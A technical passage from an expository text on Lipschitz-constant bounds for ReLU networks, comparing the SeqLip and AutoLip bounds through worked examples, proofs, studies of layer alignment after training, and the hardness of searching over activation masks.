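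The free-mask bound also has a proof that needs no derivatives, which avoids the difficulty with kinks. Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, compare the network's values at two inputs x and y. Suppose a neuron receives −1 for x and 3 for y. Its ReLU outputs are 0 and 3, so a difference of 4 going in becomes a difference of 3 coming out, and the ratio is 0.75. For a ReLU this ratio always lies between 0 and 1. Collecting the ratios of all neurons after layer k in a mask σ_k gives

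f(x) − f(y) = M_K diag(σ_{K−1}) M_{K−1} ⋯ diag(σ_1) M_1 (x − y).

The offsets cancel in the subtraction at each layer. The masks have entries in [0, 1], so the length of f(x) − f(y) is at most the free-mask bound times the length of x − y.

Combettes and Pesquet also proved that the free-mask bound is at least the norm of the plain product M_K ⋯ M_1, in which every neuron is on, and at most the product of the layer norms. If no weight is negative, the free-mask bound equals the norm of the plain product, because switching a neuron off can then only remove a non-negative contribution. They illustrated the general case using 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. On average, the free-mask bound was 45% of the product of the layer norms, and the norm of the plain product was 37%.

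Those networks have 16 hidden neurons and therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 on-off patterns, which a computer can try one by one. With three hidden layers of 20 neurons each, there are 2⁶⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁸. *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) approaches the same maximum from above instead of enumerating patterns. For a network with a single output, the quantity to maximize is a polynomial in the mask entries and the coordinates of an input direction, and a sequence of linear programs gives upper bounds that converge to its maximum. For a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the first useful program has about 1.5 million variables and the next about 930 million, unless the method can exploit missing connections in the network.

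### Splitting the product

SeqLip makes the search smaller by separating the masks from one another. Write each matrix as M_k = U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ, keeping only the positive singular values and their singular vectors, so that Σ_k is a square diagonal matrix. For three layers, the masked product becomes

U_3 Σ_3 V_3ᵀ diag(σ_2) U_2 Σ_2 V_2ᵀ diag(σ_1) U_1 Σ_1 V_1ᵀ.

The outermost matrices, U_3 and V_1ᵀ, do not affect the norm, because U_3 preserves lengths and V_1ᵀ only changes the coordinates in which the input is expressed, apart from discarding directions that M_1 sends to zero. The middle layer's Σ_2 stands between the two masks. Let Σ_2^{1/2} be the diagonal matrix of the square roots of its entries. Writing Σ_2 as Σ_2^{1/2} Σ_2^{1/2} and separating the product in the middle gives

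‖Σ_3 V_3ᵀ diag(σ_2) U_2 Σ_2^{1/2}‖ · ‖Σ_2^{1/2} V_2ᵀ diag(σ_1) U_1 Σ_1‖,

which is at least the norm of the whole product. Each factor contains a single mask, so each can be maximized without regard to the other.

The same steps work for any number of layers. Let Σ̃_k be Σ_k for the first and last layers and Σ_k^{1/2} for the layers in between. Exact SeqLip is

L_SL = ∏_{k=1}^{K−1} max ‖Σ̃_{k+1} V_{k+1}ᵀ diag(σ_k) U_k Σ̃_k‖,

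where the maximum in factor k runs over all masks σ_k with entries in [0, 1].

The indices here differ from those in Scaman and Virmaux's paper, whose formula maximizes over σ_i but has σ_{i+1} inside the norm. Its derivation also contains a mask σ_K, although no activation follows the last layer. A conference reviewer questioned the paper's indices and proposed another form of the masked product. Apart from slips in its last few indices, this form is the transpose of the product used here. A matrix and its transpose have the same norm, so both forms give the same bound.

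With three hidden layers of 20 neurons, exact SeqLip tries 3 · 2²⁰ patterns, about three million, instead of 2⁶⁰. Scaman and Virmaux consider an exhaustive search feasible up to about 20 neurons per layer. For wider layers they use an approximate search, which can miss the maximum, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

### Why exact SeqLip lies between the true constant and AutoLip

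The steps above prove that exact SeqLip is an upper bound on L(f). For any fixed set of masks, the norm of the masked product is at most the product of the K−1 factors at those masks, and each factor is at most its maximum over masks. So L(f) is at most the free-mask bound, which is at most L_SL.

To compare L_SL with AutoLip, let s_k be the spectral norm of layer k. The matrices U_k, V_{k+1}ᵀ and diag(σ_k) all have norm at most 1, so factor k is at most ‖Σ̃_{k+1}‖ · ‖Σ̃_k‖. The first and last layers each appear in one factor and contribute s_1 and s_K. Every inner layer appears in two factors and contributes √s_k to each, which makes s_k in total. Multiplying everything gives s_1 s_2 ⋯ s_K, the AutoLip bound for activations whose slopes lie in [0, 1]. Altogether,

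L(f) ≤ free-mask bound ≤ exact SeqLip ≤ AutoLip.

A three-layer network shows the effect of the square roots. Let M_1 be the column (1, 1)ᵀ, M_2 the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and M_3 the row (1, 1), with ReLUs between the layers and no offsets. The layer norms are √2, 4 and √2, so AutoLip gives 8. In exact SeqLip, the square root of Σ_2 has entries 2 and 1. Both factors are largest when all neurons are on, and each then equals √(2² + 1²) = √5, so the bound is √5 · √5 = 5. For positive x, the network computes 4x + x = 5x, so the bound equals the true constant.

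Other splits also give valid bounds. Assigning all of Σ_2 to the first factor makes the factors √17 and √2, so the bound is √34 ≈ 5.83. An unequal split can give a tighter bound than equal halves. If M_3 is (1, 0), the true constant is 4, equal halves give √5 · 2 ≈ 4.47, and assigning all of Σ_2 to the first factor gives √17 ≈ 4.12. The proof that the bound never exceeds AutoLip's holds for any split into powers of Σ_k that add up to one, so an implementation could compute several splits and keep the smallest result.

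SeqLip shares each inner layer between two factors, so it can account for misalignment between every pair of neighbouring layers. Grouping the layers into separate pairs would be simpler and would also give a valid bound. For four layers, that bound would be the largest norm of M_4 diag(σ_3) M_3 times the largest norm of M_2 diag(σ_1) M_1, which ignores any misalignment between the second and third layers.

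### A two-layer network worked by hand

A two-layer network has no inner layer to split. The only factor is the largest norm of M_2 diag(σ_1) M_1 over σ_1, so exact SeqLip equals the free-mask bound.

Take the function

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x).

Its first layer has the matrix M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ and offsets −1 and 0, and its second layer has the matrix M_2 = (1, −2). The spectral norms are √2 and √5, so AutoLip gives √10 ≈ 3.16. Exact SeqLip uses a mask (a, b), where a belongs to the neuron that receives x − 1 and b to the neuron that receives x. The masked product is the number a − 2b, and the mask has four patterns to try.

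| Mask (a, b) | Slope a − 2b | Inputs that produce the mask |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | x below 0 |
| (0, 1) | −2 | x between 0 and 1 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | x above 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | none |

The largest absolute value is 2, so exact SeqLip gives 2. An input between 0 and 1 produces the mask that gives this value, so the true Lipschitz constant is also 2.

The singular vectors explain why AutoLip's bound and the true Lipschitz constant differ by more than a third. The first layer's output direction u_1 is (1, 1)/√2, and the second layer stretches most along v_2 = (1, −2)/√5. AutoLip would be exact only if a mask could turn u_1 into v_2 or −v_2. The best mask switches the first neuron off, which leaves (0, 1)/√2. The inner product of this vector with v_2 is −2/√10, or about −0.63. Multiplying AutoLip's bound, √10, by the absolute value of this inner product gives the true constant, 2.

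In this example, the slope is −1 when both neurons are on, because their contributions partly cancel. Switching one of them off doubles the slope. The norm of M_2 M_1 would therefore be half the true constant, so a search has to consider masks with some neurons off.

The mask (1, 0) is impossible because x − 1 cannot be positive while x is negative. The free-mask bound still includes it, but this does not loosen the bound here because the mask's slope is smaller than 2.

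### Masks that no input produces

SeqLip's bound can also come from a mask that no input produces. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its matrices are M_1 = (1, −1)ᵀ and M_2 = (1, −1), both with norm √2, so AutoLip gives 2. The singular vectors u_1 and v_2 both equal (1, −1)/√2, so they are aligned and exact SeqLip also gives 2. It reaches this value with both neurons on, when the masked product is 1 · 1 + (−1) · (−1) = 2. No input turns both neurons on, because one needs a positive x and the other a negative x.

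Sbihi and colleagues remove this kind of slack by keeping the input as a variable in the optimization. They require a neuron's input to be positive wherever its mask entry is 1 and negative wherever it is 0. Their example, x − 1 written as ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x), has the same matrices, and the constrained problem gives the correct value of 1. If the constraints also let a neuron whose input is exactly zero count as either on or off, the answer goes back to 2, because both neurons receive zero at x = 1 and can both count as on. They proved that the strict and relaxed versions agree for all weights outside a set of measure zero. However, the optimization again has to choose all the masks jointly, and Sbihi and colleagues did not test it numerically.

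The offsets appear in their constraints but nowhere in SeqLip. This limits how tight SeqLip can be, because changing the offsets can change the true constant. The function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x) has the same matrices as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but both of its neurons are on when x is between −1 and 1, where its slope is 2. A valid bound computed from the matrices alone must hold for both functions, so it must be at least 2.

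The same holds for every ReLU network. For any set of on-off masks, one can choose the offsets layer by layer so that, at the input x = 0, each neuron receives a positive number if its mask entry is 1 and a negative number if it is 0. The chosen masks then occur at x = 0 and at all nearby inputs. The free-mask bound is therefore the largest Lipschitz constant that any choice of offsets can give a ReLU network with these matrices, so no valid bound based on the matrices alone can be smaller. For a two-layer network, exact SeqLip equals the free-mask bound.

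If the rows of M_1 are linearly independent, exact SeqLip equals L(f) for a two-layer network, whatever its offsets. This is because M_1 x takes every possible value as x varies, and adding an offset does not change that, so every mask occurs for some input. Scaman and Virmaux use such networks in their proof that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so computing exact SeqLip is NP-hard too.

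Independent rows require at least as many inputs as first-layer neurons. A digit classifier with 784 input pixels and one hidden layer of 128 neurons has independent rows for almost all weights, so exact SeqLip would give its global constant, but searching all 2¹²⁸ masks is infeasible. Some of the inputs that produce those masks may look nothing like digits, but the global constant covers them too.

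With few inputs, most masks are impossible. If a network has two inputs and 20 first-layer neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane. Twenty lines divide the plane into at most 211 regions, so at most 211 of the 1,048,576 masks occur on an open set of inputs. The bound may still be exact, depending on whether the worst mask is possible. It is exact for ReLU(x − 1) − 2 ReLU(x), even though the rows are not independent.

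In deeper networks, independent rows in the first layer are no longer enough, because later layers receive ReLU outputs, which are never negative. In the earlier example y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y), the first neuron's input 1000x can be any number, but the second neuron's input −1000y is never positive.

### What the split loses

For networks with three or more layers, SeqLip's bound can be loose even when the free-mask bound is exact. Let M_1 be (1, 0)ᵀ, M_2 the two-by-two identity matrix and M_3 the row (0, 1). The first layer puts the input in the first coordinate, the middle layer leaves both coordinates unchanged, and the last layer outputs only the second. Masks rescale coordinates without mixing them, so the masked product is 0 for every choice of masks, and the free-mask bound and the true constant are both 0.

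AutoLip gives 1 · 1 · 1 = 1. Exact SeqLip multiplies the norm of diag(σ_1)(1, 0)ᵀ, which is 1 when the first neuron is on, by the norm of (0, 1) diag(σ_2), which is 1 when the second neuron is on. The product is also 1, so exact SeqLip is no better than AutoLip here. The first factor reaches its maximum along the first coordinate and the second along the second coordinate, but a norm measures only the amount of stretching, not its direction. SeqLip detects misalignment only between neighbouring layers, and in this network each layer is perfectly aligned with its neighbour while the first layer conflicts with the third.

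The loss also depends on how the weights are scaled. The rescaling that Kuang and colleagues used against the product of norms multiplies a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. This leaves the free-mask bound unchanged, because the scaling matrices are diagonal and can move past the masks and cancel. Exact SeqLip therefore doesn't change under this rescaling in a two-layer network. It stays at √10 for the network in the first section whose product of norms rose from 4 to 28.4.

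With more layers, rescaling changes the singular values of the inner matrices, and exact SeqLip changes with them. In the network whose true constant is 0, multiplying the incoming weight of the second neuron in the first hidden layer by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves M_1 unchanged, because the incoming weight is 0, but makes M_2 the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01. The second factor falls to √0.01 = 0.1, and so does exact SeqLip, while AutoLip remains at 1. Rescaling in the opposite direction raises exact SeqLip to 10 and AutoLip to 100. The gap between exact SeqLip and the free-mask bound therefore depends partly on which weights are used to represent the same function.

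### Activations with slopes outside [0, 1]

The proof used only one property of the activations, that the ratio between the change in output and the change in input always lies in [0, 1]. More generally, *ECLipsE* (2024), which presents another method of bounding Lipschitz constants, calls an activation slope-restricted in [α, β] if this ratio always lies between α and β. Replacing [0, 1] with [α, β] in the definition of the masks adapts both the free-mask bound and exact SeqLip to such an activation. The convexity argument still applies, so a search tries α and β for each neuron instead of 0 and 1. For the sigmoid, the interval [0, 1/4] gives a tighter bound than [0, 1].

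The interval has to be wider for GELU, whose slope ranges from about −0.129 to 1.129 (*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, 2025). The slopes at z and −z add up to 1, so the maximum at z = √2 comes with the minimum at z = −√2.

The negative slopes matter more for SeqLip than for AutoLip. Consider

f(x) = GELU(x + √2) − GELU(x − √2),

with M_1 = (1, 1)ᵀ and M_2 = (1, −1). At x = 0, the first neuron has its largest slope and the second its smallest, so the slope of f is 1.129 − (−0.129) ≈ 1.26. The masked product is a − b. With entries in [0, 1], its largest absolute value is 1, which is below the true constant. Multiplying by GELU's Lipschitz constant, the correction that makes AutoLip valid, gives only 1.129, which is still too low. With entries in [−0.129, 1.129], the maximum is 1.26, as it should be. AutoLip, with the factor of 1.129 included, gives √2 · 1.129 · √2 ≈ 2.26. It does not need the lower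 end of the interval, because it never takes credit for cancellation between neurons, whereas SeqLip does.

Combettes and Pesquet treat such activations similarly, if the activation's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Their masks have entries in [1 − 2α, 1], where α is now a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation. This interval is [0, 1] for ReLU, which has α = 1/2, and [−1, 1] for the absolute value, which has α = 1. They scale Swish by 10/11 to reduce its steepest slope to about 1, which gives α = 0.546 and an interval of about [−0.09, 1].

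With any of these intervals, exact SeqLip still never exceeds AutoLip. The norm of diag(σ_k) is at most the larger of |α| and |β|, where α and β are the ends of the interval. If the interval is as narrow as the activation allows, this bound equals the activation's Lipschitz constant, and AutoLip multiplies by the same constant for that activation.

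## How much misaligned singular vectors can lower the bound

Exact SeqLip never exceeds AutoLip, and a separate theorem by Scaman and Virmaux bounds the ratio between them. This bound depends on how well a mask can align u_k with v_{k+1} in neighbouring layers, and on the ratio r_k of each layer's second singular value to its first. The theorem guarantees a large improvement over AutoLip only if the vectors align badly and the ratios r_k are small.

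### The theorem

For each pair of consecutive layers, let c_k be the largest value of |⟨σ_k · v_{k+1}, u_k⟩| over all masks σ_k with entries in [0, 1], where σ_k · v_{k+1} multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Writing L_AL for the AutoLip bound, the theorem states

L_SL ≤ L_AL · ∏_{k=1}^{K−1} √((1 − r_k − r_{k+1}) c_k² + r_k + r_{k+1} + r_k r_{k+1}).

If both ratios are zero, the square root equals c_k. If c_k is 1, the square root equals √(1 + r_k r_{k+1}), which is at least 1, so the theorem does not lower the bound for that pair.

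Finding c_k requires no search over masks, because the inner product is a sum of one term per neuron, and the best mask keeps either all the positive terms or all the negative ones. For u_k = (0.6, 0.8) and v_{k+1} = (0.8, −0.6), the terms are 0.48 and −0.48. The vectors are perpendicular, but switching off either neuron leaves an overlap of 0.48, so c_k = 0.48. In general, c_k is the average of the plain overlap |⟨u_k, v_{k+1}⟩| and the sum of the terms' absolute values. That sum is at most 1, so c_k lies between |⟨u_k, v_{k+1}⟩| and (1 + |⟨u_k, v_{k+1}⟩|)/2.

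### Proof by blocks

Factor k of exact SeqLip is the largest norm, over σ_k, of the matrix Σ̃_{k+1} V_{k+1}ᵀ diag(σ_k) U_k Σ̃_k. The factor's share of the AutoLip bound is the product of the leading entries of Σ̃_{k+1} and Σ̃_k. Let a be the second entry of Σ̃_{k+1} divided by its first, let b be the same ratio for Σ̃_k, and let t = ⟨σ_k · v_{k+1}, u_k⟩. Dividing the matrix by the factor's share and separating its first row and column from the rest gives four blocks.

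| From layer k | To layer k+1 | Norm of the block |
|---|---|---|
| u_k | v_{k+1} | \|t\| |
| u_k | the other directions | at most a√(1 − t²) |
| the other directions | v_{k+1} | at most b√(1 − t²) |
| the other directions | the other directions | at most ab |

The square roots come from Pythagoras' theorem. The masked vector σ_k · u_k has length at most 1 and component t along v_{k+1}, so its component orthogonal to v_{k+1} has length at most √(1 − t²). The same argument applies to σ_k · v_{k+1} and u_k.

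Replacing each block with a bound on its norm gives a two-by-two matrix whose norm is at least that of the original. If the first coordinate of an input vector has length p and the rest has length q, then the first output coordinate has length at most |t|p + b√(1 − t²)q, and the rest of the output has length at most a√(1 − t²)p + abq. Multiplying the two-by-two matrix by (p, q) gives these two bounds.

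The small matrix's norm is at most its Frobenius norm, whose square is

t² + (a² + b²)(1 − t²) + a²b².

For inner layers, Σ̃_k contains the square roots of the singular values, so b² = r_k. For the first layer b² = r_1², and for the last a² = r_K², which are no larger than r_1 and r_K. The expression grows with a² and b², so substituting r_{k+1} and r_k preserves the inequality and gives

(1 − r_k − r_{k+1}) t² + r_k + r_{k+1} + r_k r_{k+1}.

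If r_k + r_{k+1} is at most 1, this is largest when |t| = c_k, which proves the theorem for that factor. If the sum exceeds 1, the theorem's expression is at least 1, so the theorem still holds because the factor never exceeds its share of the AutoLip bound.

Scaman and Virmaux's proof is slightly different, and one of its steps is wrong. They put the first three blocks in one matrix and the fourth in another, then claim that the squared norm of the sum is at most the sum of the squared norms. For a counterexample, let U_k and V_{k+1} both be rotations by 45 degrees, let all singular values be 1, and let the mask be (1, 0). All four entries of the resulting matrix have size 1/2, and its squared norm is 1. The squared norms of the three-block matrix and the fourth block are 0.65 and 0.25, which sum to only 0.90. The theorem still holds because their next step bounds the three-block matrix's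 norm by its Frobenius norm, which leads to the same final expression as the proof above.

The two-layer network from the first section, with M_1 having rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) and M_2 = (1, 1), shows how tight the theorem's bound can be. For this network, r_1 is 1/2, r_2 is 0 because M_2 has only one singular value, and c_1 is 1/√2. The theorem gives a bound of 4 · √0.75 ≈ 3.46, between AutoLip's bound of 4 and the true constant of √10 ≈ 3.16. The proof also allows r_1² in place of r_1 for the first layer, which gives the exact value, 4 · √0.625 = √10.

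### Random directions and the factor 1/π

Scaman and Virmaux state in a lemma that, for two independent directions each uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, c_k tends to 1/π ≈ 0.318 as the number of neurons n in the layer grows.

The proof writes the random directions as u = U/‖U‖ and v = V/‖V‖, where U and V have independent standard normal coordinates. The sum of the positive terms of ⟨u, v⟩ is then the average of max(0, U_i V_i) over the neurons, divided by the root mean squares of the coordinates of U and of V. By the law of large numbers, both root mean squares tend to 1, and the average tends to its expected value. Since U_i V_i is positive half the time, that value is

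½ · E|U_i| · E|V_i| = ½ · √(2/π) · √(2/π) = 1/π.

By symmetry, the negative terms add up to −1/π in the limit. A mask that keeps only the terms of one sign therefore reaches an overlap of 1/π, while the plain inner product tends to 0 because the positive and negative sums cancel.

If the singular-value ratios are negligible, each of the K−1 activation layers lowers the bound by a factor of π, so SeqLip is about L_AL/π^{K−1}. For K = 5, that is about 97 times smaller than AutoLip. Scaman and Virmaux describe the factor π^{K−1} as the best improvement one can hope for. With random directions in wide layers, the improvement cannot be larger, because t is an entry of the block matrix and the norm of a matrix is at least the absolute value of any entry. Factor k is therefore never less than c_k times its share of AutoLip.

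Layers of ordinary width fall somewhat short of this limit. Two random unit vectors in 100 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 0.08 in absolute value, which raises c_k to about 0.36. Four such factors lower the bound by a factor of about 60 instead of 97.

Luo and colleagues present L_AL/π^{K−1} as an approximation of the true Lipschitz constant, but their argument only supports it as an approximation of SeqLip's upper bound. The true constant can be much smaller. For example, in a two-layer ReLU network without offsets whose matrices each have a single nonzero singular value, the first layer sends every input to a multiple of u_1. The ReLU can therefore only keep the neurons where u_1 is positive or those where it is negative, whereas SeqLip's best mask depends on the signs of both u_1 and v_2. With 100 neurons and random directions for u_1 and v_2, the true constant is typically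 about 8% of AutoLip's bound, while exact SeqLip is about 36% of it.

### How quickly the gain fades

The gain shrinks quickly once the second singular value is no longer negligible. The table uses c_k = 1/π and the same ratio r for every layer.

| Ratio r | Factor per activation layer | Guaranteed gain for K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 97 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 4.0 |
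| 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

The factor reaches 1 at r ≈ 0.41. For larger ratios the theorem promises nothing, although exact SeqLip still cannot exceed AutoLip.

The square roots in SeqLip's split explain much of this sensitivity. If an inner layer's second singular value is a tenth of its first, the corresponding ratio in Σ̃_k is √0.1 ≈ 0.32, so a direction that the layer stretches a tenth as much counts for almost a third as much in each factor. For a two-layer network, the proof also holds with r² in place of r for both layers. With r = 0.1 and c_1 = 1/π, this lowers the factor from 0.54 to 0.35.

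Scaman and Virmaux tested the ideal case on artificial networks with 100 neurons per layer. They built each matrix as U diag(λ) Vᵀ from random orthogonal matrices U and V, and set the first singular value to 1 and all the others to r. AutoLip's bound is therefore 1 at every depth, and any decrease in SeqLip comes from misalignment. SeqLip fell as they added layers, and for small r it came close to the theoretical limit. With layers this wide, the SeqLip values presumably come from the approximate search, so they may be slightly too low.

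The construction also limits how much SeqLip can lower the bound when r is larger. In a network of this kind with at least three layers, switching every neuron on already makes each factor at least √r. At r = 0.5, no factor can be below 0.71, so each activation layer lowers the bound by at most a factor of 1.41, however badly the leading singular vectors align.

SeqLip can also lower the bound a great deal when the ratios are large. Suppose that M_1 copies two inputs to the first two of four neurons, and M_2 uses only the last two. Both layers have two singular values equal to 1, so both ratios are 1 and the theorem is uninformative. But no mask can move a signal from one neuron to another, so exact SeqLip is 0. The theorem doesn't capture this because it is based on only one leading direction per layer.

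### Training can align the layers

Random directions are a reasonable model of a network's singular vectors before training. But every layer adapts to the others during training, and Scaman and Virmaux acknowledge that the singular vectors of different layers are then no longer independent.

The clearest theory concerns deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) studies such networks with one output, trained to classify points from two linearly separable classes. It proves that under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the overlap |⟨u_k, v_{k+1}⟩| tends to 1. Each weight matrix, divided by its Frobenius norm, also approaches a matrix with a single nonzero singular value, so r_k tends to 0.

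The proof relies on a quantity that gradient flow leaves unchanged,

M_{k+1}ᵀ M_{k+1} − M_k M_kᵀ.

The singular value decomposition turns M_{k+1}ᵀ M_{k+1} into a sum over the right singular vectors of layer k+1, each weighted by its squared singular value, and M_k M_kᵀ into the same kind of sum over the left singular vectors of layer k. The loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the weights grow without limit while the difference between the two matrices stays fixed. The difference therefore becomes negligible relative to the weights, and the two layers come to share the same singular values and these singular vectors. The last matrix is a single row with only one nonzero singular value, so each earlier matrix also comes to have one dominant singular value.

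Ji and Telgarsky also show how fast this happens. The squared overlap is at least 1 − c/‖M_{k+1}‖², and their bound on the remaining singular values implies that r_k² is at most c′/‖M_k‖², where the constants c and c′ depend only on the initial weights. If both constants are at most 10, then once the norms reach 10, the squared overlap is at least 0.9 and r_k² is at most 0.1.

In this setting, training produces the small ratios that the theorem needs but removes the misalignment between singular vectors. The product of the layer norms approaches the norm of the whole linear map, so in the limit SeqLip cannot lower the bound any further.

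A ReLU disturbs this balance. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (Lee, 2026) derives how the same difference changes in one step of noisy gradient descent, with the offsets added to M_k as an extra column. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, shrinks the difference by a fixed proportion at each step. The ReLU adds a term that can keep the layers misaligned. This term's entry for a pair of neurons is zero if both are on for exactly the same training examples. Lee therefore expects neighbouring layers to align where the neurons in their leading directions switch on and off together.

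Lee tested this on networks with five linear layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer, which learned to add two numbers modulo 113. Of these, 512 were trained with the optimizer AdamW and 512 with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. Lee measured the plain overlap |⟨u_k, v_{k+1}⟩| for the three pairs of adjacent layers from 2 to 5. Unrelated directions in 256 dimensions overlap by about 0.05. In the AdamW networks, the average overlap rose steeply until step 30,000 and stayed close to 1 from step 50,000 on. With Langevin dynamics, the alignment was only partial, and layers 2 and 3 did not align. Their leading directions involved many neurons that were off for some examples, as the derivation predicts.

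The plain overlap is at most c_k, which is at most SeqLip's factor relative to AutoLip. If the overlap is 0.95 for all three pairs, their factors together can lower the bound by at most 14%, whatever the other singular values are. SeqLip can therefore improve only a little on AutoLip for the well-aligned AdamW networks, except possibly between layers 1 and 2, which Lee did not include.

When singular vectors align in a ReLU network, SeqLip can lose its advantage over AutoLip and still greatly overestimate the Lipschitz constant, unlike in a linear network. In the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), both bounds are twice the true constant.

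### Alignment in larger networks

Lee's AdamW networks learned a small arithmetic task, with strong weight decay and many training steps after they had fitted the examples. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports much weaker alignment in larger networks: an image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator (UNet), a speech recognizer (LSTM) and a transformer language model. It compares the first left singular vector of one matrix with the first right singular vector of the next, the second with the second, and so on. A little alignment appeared among the leading vectors soon after training began, then became more diffuse.

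Some conditions produced more alignment. A fully connected network trained on correct labels kept its middle layers aligned even without weight decay, while with random labels the alignment appeared and then vanished. The transformer's leading singular vectors aligned tightly only at the highest weight decay. Its query and key matrices also aligned in ordinary training, but no activation function separates them, so they are not the kind of pair SeqLip treats.

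Weak alignment can reduce the bound, but these overlaps don't determine by how much. When the plain overlap is near 0, c_k can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.5, depending on how the terms of the inner product cancel. If a layer's first two singular values are nearly equal, small changes in the weights can also swap or mix its first two singular vectors. Comparing first with first and second with second may then show little alignment even if the two layers' leading pairs of vectors span the same plane.

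### Singular-value ratios after training

Training often concentrates a matrix's strength in a few directions, but the usual measures of concentration do not determine r_k. One such measure is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. In Lee's AdamW networks, the average stable rank of layers 2 to 5 fell to about 6 or 7. A 256-by-256 matrix with stable rank 6 has an r_k of at least √(5/255) ≈ 0.14, which occurs when all the singular values after the first are equal. If six singular values are equal and the rest are zero, r_k is 1. Even with an r_k of 0.14 and random directions, the theorem guarantees a gain of only about 1.6 per activation layer.

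Ji and Telgarsky looked for concentration in AlexNet trained on small colour photographs. They divided the spectral norm of each of its three dense layers by the Frobenius norm, which equals 1 over the square root of the stable rank. All three ratios were much larger than their minimum possible values. But the minimum for the 4,096-by-4,096 layer is 1/64 ≈ 0.016, so a matrix can exceed it many times over and still have many large singular values. A ratio of 0.3, for example, corresponds to a stable rank of about 11. The ratios also describe each layer separately, so they don't show whether consecutive layers align.

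Another measure, the effective rank, is computed from the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1. It ranges from 1 for a matrix with a single nonzero singular value to the full dimension when all singular values are equal. In the four larger networks of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, it generally fell during training, and more weight decay made it fall further. But a low effective rank does not guarantee a small r_k. A matrix with two equal singular values has effective rank 2 and r_k = 1. r_k can also be small when the effective rank is higher. A matrix with one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.01 has effective rank 20 and r_k = 0.01, which is almost ideal for the theorem. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), which discusses compressing language models, notes that the stable rank can stay near 1 while many weaker directions remain active.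 A stable rank near 1 is favourable for the theorem, because a stable rank of 1.01 forces r_k to be at most 0.1.

Studies of the full set of singular values in a layer suggest that trained layers often have several large ones. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a bulk of small singular values with a tail of larger ones, and derives this shape from the randomness of gradient descent. In its equations, neighbouring singular values repel each other, which keeps the first two from coinciding but does not make the second small. For image classifiers, *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) finds about as many outlying singular values in an intermediate layer as there are classes. A classifier with ten classes would then have about ten large singular values in each such layer, and if the first two are of similar size, r_k is close to 1.

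The block proof can be adapted to such a layer by grouping its m largest singular values together. Replace |t| with the norm of the m-by-m block that connects the leading directions of the two layers, and let C be the largest value of this norm over all masks. Let ρ_k be the (m+1)th singular value of layer k divided by its first. The factor is then at most

√(C² + ρ_k + ρ_{k+1} + ρ_k ρ_{k+1})

times its share of AutoLip. With ten outliers and a weak bulk, the ratios ρ_k can be small even if r_k is close to 1. However, C is harder to compute than c_k, because the best mask no longer follows from the signs of a single list of products. It is also at least as large as c_k, since a mask has more directions to align.

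## Searching for the worst mask, and why the answer can be too low

Exact SeqLip needs K−1 separate searches, one per activation layer. Each search looks for the mask σ that maximizes

‖A diag(σ) B‖,

where A = Σ̃_{k+1} V_{k+1}ᵀ comes from the linear layer after the activations and B = U_k Σ̃_k from the linear layer before them. For layers too wide for an exhaustive search, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which can stop at a mask that gives less than the maximum. The product of the factors may then lie below the true Lipschitz constant.

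### Corners of a cube

With n neurons, the masks fill an n-dimensional cube whose corners are the on-off masks. The factor is a convex function of the mask, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, as in the section on SeqLip.

Convex functions are usually easy to minimize because they have no false minima, so a search that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point. Maximizing them is harder because several corners can each be higher than everything around them, and you can't tell from one such corner whether another is higher.

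The number of corners doubles with each added neuron. A computer that evaluates a million norms per second would need about a second to check every corner for 20 neurons, 13 days for 40, and 36,000 years for 60.

Two-layer networks with one output and few inputs allow a shortcut. Let a_j be row j of M_1 multiplied by the output weight of neuron j. The masked product is the sum of the vectors a_j for the neurons that are on, so exact SeqLip is the length of the longest such sum. If the longest sum points in direction q, it includes every vector with a positive component along q and none with a negative one, because otherwise adding or removing that vector would lengthen it. The search therefore only needs to try the masks that some direction q produces in this way. With two inputs and n neurons, turning q through a full circle changes the mask at most 2n times, so 20 neurons leave at most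 40 masks to try instead of 1,048,576.

*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) gives a limit of 2 Σ_{j=0}^{d−1} C(n−1, j) candidate masks for a layer with n neurons and d inputs, where C(n−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n−1. For 100 neurons, the limit is 9,902 masks with three inputs and about 3.8 trillion with ten. Image classifiers have hundreds of inputs or more, so the shortcut does not help with them.

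### Why the search is NP-hard

Scaman and Virmaux prove that the problem is NP-hard by turning another NP-hard problem into it. That problem is to maximize

Σ_i (h_iᵀσ)²

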